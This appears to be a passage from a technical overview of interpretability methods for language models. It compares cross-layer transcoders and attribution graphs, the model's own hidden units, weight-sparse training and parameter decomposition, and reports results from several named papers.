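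The pair feature looks like a detour, but an argument about thresholds shows why the model needs a step like it. The input of a feature that reads two numbers is a sum p(a) + q(b), with one part from each number. Whatever p and q are,

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

Suppose each number adds a separate contribution to a feature, which is active when the two contributions total more than a threshold. The pairs 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 use the same four contributions as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both of the first two pairs, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, so it cannot detect only sums of 5 directly from the two numbers. Features for particular pairs have to be computed first. The same limit applies to ungated hidden units.

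Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in Haiku itself. When they reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path collapsed, the path for size stayed mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98. That looks like the original size combined with the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. There is strong evidence that the two paths are separate, but the graph doesn't predict exact answers.

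### What the replacement leaves out

When features from the largest CLT replaced the feed-forward blocks of the 18-layer model, the most probable next token matched the original model's for 50% of prompts. The prompts were moderately hard ones that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Small errors build up in the modified model because each layer receives the imperfect output of the layers before it.

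| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest CLT | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

In an attribution graph, the missing part of each block's output appears as an error node. Adding these nodes guarantees that the graph's output matches the model's exactly, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. Nothing leads into an error node, so a trace that reaches one stops there. Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled letters and capitals. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

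Freezing attention causes a different gap, because the graph doesn't show why a head attended to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes the later one, but it misses the interesting step, which is that a head attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but not to anything about 1945.

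Kamath and colleagues later scored pairs of features by how much they raise a head's attention. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes this as progress, but says it rarely gives simple circuits because the same behaviour is spread over several heads.

Graphs also omit inactive features, although an answer can depend on a feature being off. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, and explaining a made-up answer requires knowing what switched them off. Ameisen and colleagues found the features by comparing prompts about a famous person with prompts about an invented one, a method that requires knowing what to look for.

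### Do the features have the right size and shape?

Ideally, each feature would match one concept, but which features an SAE or transcoder finds depends on how many it can learn. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Features also became more specific as the CLT grew, which researchers call feature splitting.

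The sparsity penalty itself encourages merged features. Suppose the word "digital" adds 3 along one direction, and a legal context adds 4 along a perpendicular one. Two separate features have a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. One merged feature for "digital in a legal text" rebuilds the same vector with a penalty of √(3² + 4²) = 5. A penalty that counts active features is also lower for one feature than for two. With enough features available, training can create a merged feature for every common context, leaving the general feature to cover only the remaining cases.

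Ameisen and colleagues deal with splitting by grouping related features by hand, which is slow and leaves room for judgement. The Matryoshka autoencoder is another remedy, designed to let broad and narrow features coexist. One could also argue that fine distinctions are real and a larger dictionary resolves more of them. The interpretability company Goodfire agrees that this happens but sees it as a weakness, because a larger SAE then describes the same behaviour in finer detail without getting closer to a single, most economical description.

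A second difficulty is the assumption that a feature is a direction. A model might place the seven days of the week around a circle, so that two coordinates locate each day and "three days later" is a rotation. An SAE may well use seven separate features, one for each day, and its list of features would not show that Monday is next to Tuesday. Engels and colleagues (2024) reported circular representations of this kind in language models. Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that a model represented the number of characters in a line along a curve.

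Researchers have studied how models add numbers using both separate features and subspaces. Ameisen and colleagues discuss work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found low-dimensional subspaces that represent a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 or 100. Keeping only these subspaces preserved much of the model's performance. The CLT's features for last digits and rough sizes seem to describe the same structure more coarsely. But some important features, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, have no simple description in terms of repeating cycles. So neither account is complete, and separate features can be useful even where the underlying shape is a curve.

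### The right output for the wrong reason

A replacement can also reproduce every vector while computing it differently from the original model. Suppose the block in layer 3 turns "Dallas" into "Texas", and the block in layer 9 turns "Texas" into "Austin". A single cross-layer feature for "Dallas" could write "Texas" to the first block's output and "Austin" to the second's. Both outputs would be correct with one active feature instead of two, so the sparsity penalty favours this shortcut. The difference would show only if something erased "Texas" between the two layers, because the original model would then no longer produce "Austin" but the replacement still would.

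Ameisen and colleagues recognise this risk in the Copenhagen example. In the graph from ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer, and the CLT's graph can't show this reinforcement.

They checked for such differences with interventions. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off in the model. They also made the same change in the replacement and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

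This supports using attribution graphs to suggest mechanisms that researchers then test in the original model. The tests are coarse, though, because the team usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest.

### Are the model's own units good enough?

All of these problems come from the replacement, which may not be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the hidden units work just as well if one looks in the right place and measures their importance properly.

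Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B and subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each candidate set of parts, they held everything outside the set at its average value and measured the gap m between the two verbs' logits:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

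If the gap is 4 for the full model, 0 with nothing active, and 3.6 for the circuit alone, then faithfulness is 0.9. They also switched off the circuit and kept everything else. The same ratio, now called completeness, should then be close to 0.

Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of the feed-forward blocks' outputs as the "neurons", although the residual stream has no privileged basis. When Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden units before the down-projection, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. SAE features still performed slightly better.

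A better measure of importance closed that gap. One can estimate a unit's importance by multiplying its activation by the gradient, the rate at which the logit gap changes with that activation, but ordinary gradients are noisy in deep models. RelP instead makes the calculation linear by freezing the quantities that an attribution graph freezes, plus the sigmoid part of SiLU. With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 hidden units were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and circuits made of SAE features were no smaller.

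Arora and colleagues also repeated an experiment Anthropic had done with a CLT, in which the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP found 257 important units in the chat version of Llama. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Across 50 such questions, turning a single unit in layer 23 up or down could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

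Ameisen and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion because CLTs beat hidden units on all their measures, but they had selected units by how active they were. Arora and colleagues object that a fair comparison would have applied the same gradient-based tracing to hidden units. The objection is reasonable because a very active unit can have little effect on the answer, and it fits the earlier finding that these units are nearly as easy to interpret as SAE features.

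Still, choosing between two forms of a verb is an easy task, and a short list of units is only part of the explanation. When the researchers also selected connections among the 1,000 most important units, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many units for a person to interpret easily. RelP also freezes attention weights when it assigns importance, so, like attribution graphs, it doesn't explain how the model computes those weights.

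### Training a model to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead of the method of analysis. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. A hidden unit in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the stream, so the model can't easily spread a concept over many units.

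Researchers tested sparse and ordinary models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of model parts that could solve it while the other parts were held at their average values. These sets, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary model with the same loss.

One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark:

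- In the first layer, one hidden unit detects opening quotation marks of both kinds. Another has a positive output for double marks and a negative one for single marks.
- In layer 10, an attention head uses the first signal as a key, so it attends to the opening mark.
- The head copies the second signal as a value, which tells the model which mark to write.

The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it includes the attention step that attribution graphs leave out. Its two units and the head's key and value channels have only 41 connections in total.

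Another circuit counts open brackets to determine whether a list should end with one bracket or two. It does this by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the full model would make mistakes when a long list diluted the average or an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment raised it. The model made the predicted mistakes in both cases. Correctly predicting behaviour on new inputs is stronger evidence for a circuit than reproducing the model's behaviour on the inputs used to find it.

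A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a leading model. More complex circuits were also less tidy. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections, and the parts omitted from the short description add another 1,217.

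They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, using learned maps called bridges to translate between the two models' vectors. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into a four-layer dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second example worked less well. If bridges can be made to work at scale, a sparse model could help explain a narrow but important behaviour of a large one.

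### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition takes a trained model and divides its weight matrices into simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each piece is a rank-one matrix that reads the stream or the wide vector along v and writes along u, like a hidden unit without its activation function. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the pieces can separate computations in superposition. The pieces should add up to the original weights, and only a few should matter for any given token.

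*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) first applied this to a whole language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. A separate network predicts each piece's importance for each token as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, the program multiplies each piece by a number between g and 1 and checks that the model's output stays the same. An unimportant piece can therefore be anywhere from fully off to fully on.

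*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a predecessor from 2025, chose these multipliers at random. The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the multipliers that change the output most. Suppose one piece raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only tested removing all the unimportant pieces together could discard them. VPD also tests removing just one, which changes the logit by 5, so both must be counted as important.

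The same requirement discourages splitting one piece into many. If training replaced a piece with ten near-copies and marked only one as important, the other nine would still add to the output whenever the program switched them on. With an average multiplier of one half on those nine, the output would be 5.5 times as large as it should be. Consistent with this, when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all their available features at every size tested.

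VPD can also break attention into pieces. In the second layer, one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing that query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces barely affected it. Because the pieces extend across heads, they can describe behaviour that no head performs alone.

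The match with the original model is far from perfect, however.

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Share of training computation that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

With only the important pieces, the model does no better than the original did after 12% of its training. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10% for GPT-4 when an SAE with 16 million features replaced a single layer, though the models are too different to rank directly. The explanation also doesn't hold for every combination of supposedly unimportant pieces. After 20 steps of searching for harmful multipliers, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.8 nats, and after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete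 resistance to such multipliers wouldn't be desirable.

VPD gave a lower loss than transcoders with the same number of active parts, but not when the researchers trained all the methods on the same objective.

#### Reaching larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) report in *Weights Read and Write Features* that VPD works poorly in larger models. They gave a language model four texts that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, the language model was right 20% of the time for VPD's pieces, the same as guessing, and 62% of the time for pieces from their own method, ASPD.

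ASPD trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through the later layers. At the same time, it learns SAE-like features of the stream, each of which switches one piece on or off. This worked for a matrix in Qwen3 8B, which is about 120 times as large as the model Bushnaq and colleagues used, but Cao and colleagues evaluated only one matrix per model.

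Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. VPD relied on that requirement to protect against splitting and cancelling pieces, so the gain in scale may come with some of the problems that parameter decomposition was supposed to solve. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation, so splitting weights and splitting activations are less distinct than they first appear.

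### Comparing the explanations

| Approach | Largest model | Size of explanation | Match with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 235 active features per token, plus error nodes | 21.7% reconstruction error; attention unexplained |
| The model's own hidden units | Llama 3.1 8B | About 200 units for one grammar task | Nearly perfect on that task; attention frozen when tracing |
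| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 12 nodes and 9 connections for the simplest circuit | The circuit solves the task, attention included |
| VPD | 67 million parameters | 205 pieces per token | Loss of 2.94 instead of 2.71; weak against a long adversarial search |
| ASPD | One matrix in Qwen3 8B | 32 pieces per token | Not trained to survive arbitrary removals |

The sizes in this table can't be compared directly, because they count different kinds of parts and cover different amounts of behavior. A circuit of 200 hidden units explains one choice between two words, whereas 205 pieces have to account for everything the small model does at a token. A CLT feature in an early layer has a separate output vector for every later block, while a gated hidden unit consists of three vectors that the model already contains.

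An explanation can also be short for each token but long for the whole model. Each VPD piece in the four-layer model contains 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so the 205 pieces used for a typical token contain at most 787,000, less than 3% of the 28 million parameters in the model's layers. But the nearly 10,000 pieces used across all texts contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the layers themselves. The decomposition makes it much easier to see which weights matter for a particular token, but someone trying to understand the entire model would have about as much to work through as before.
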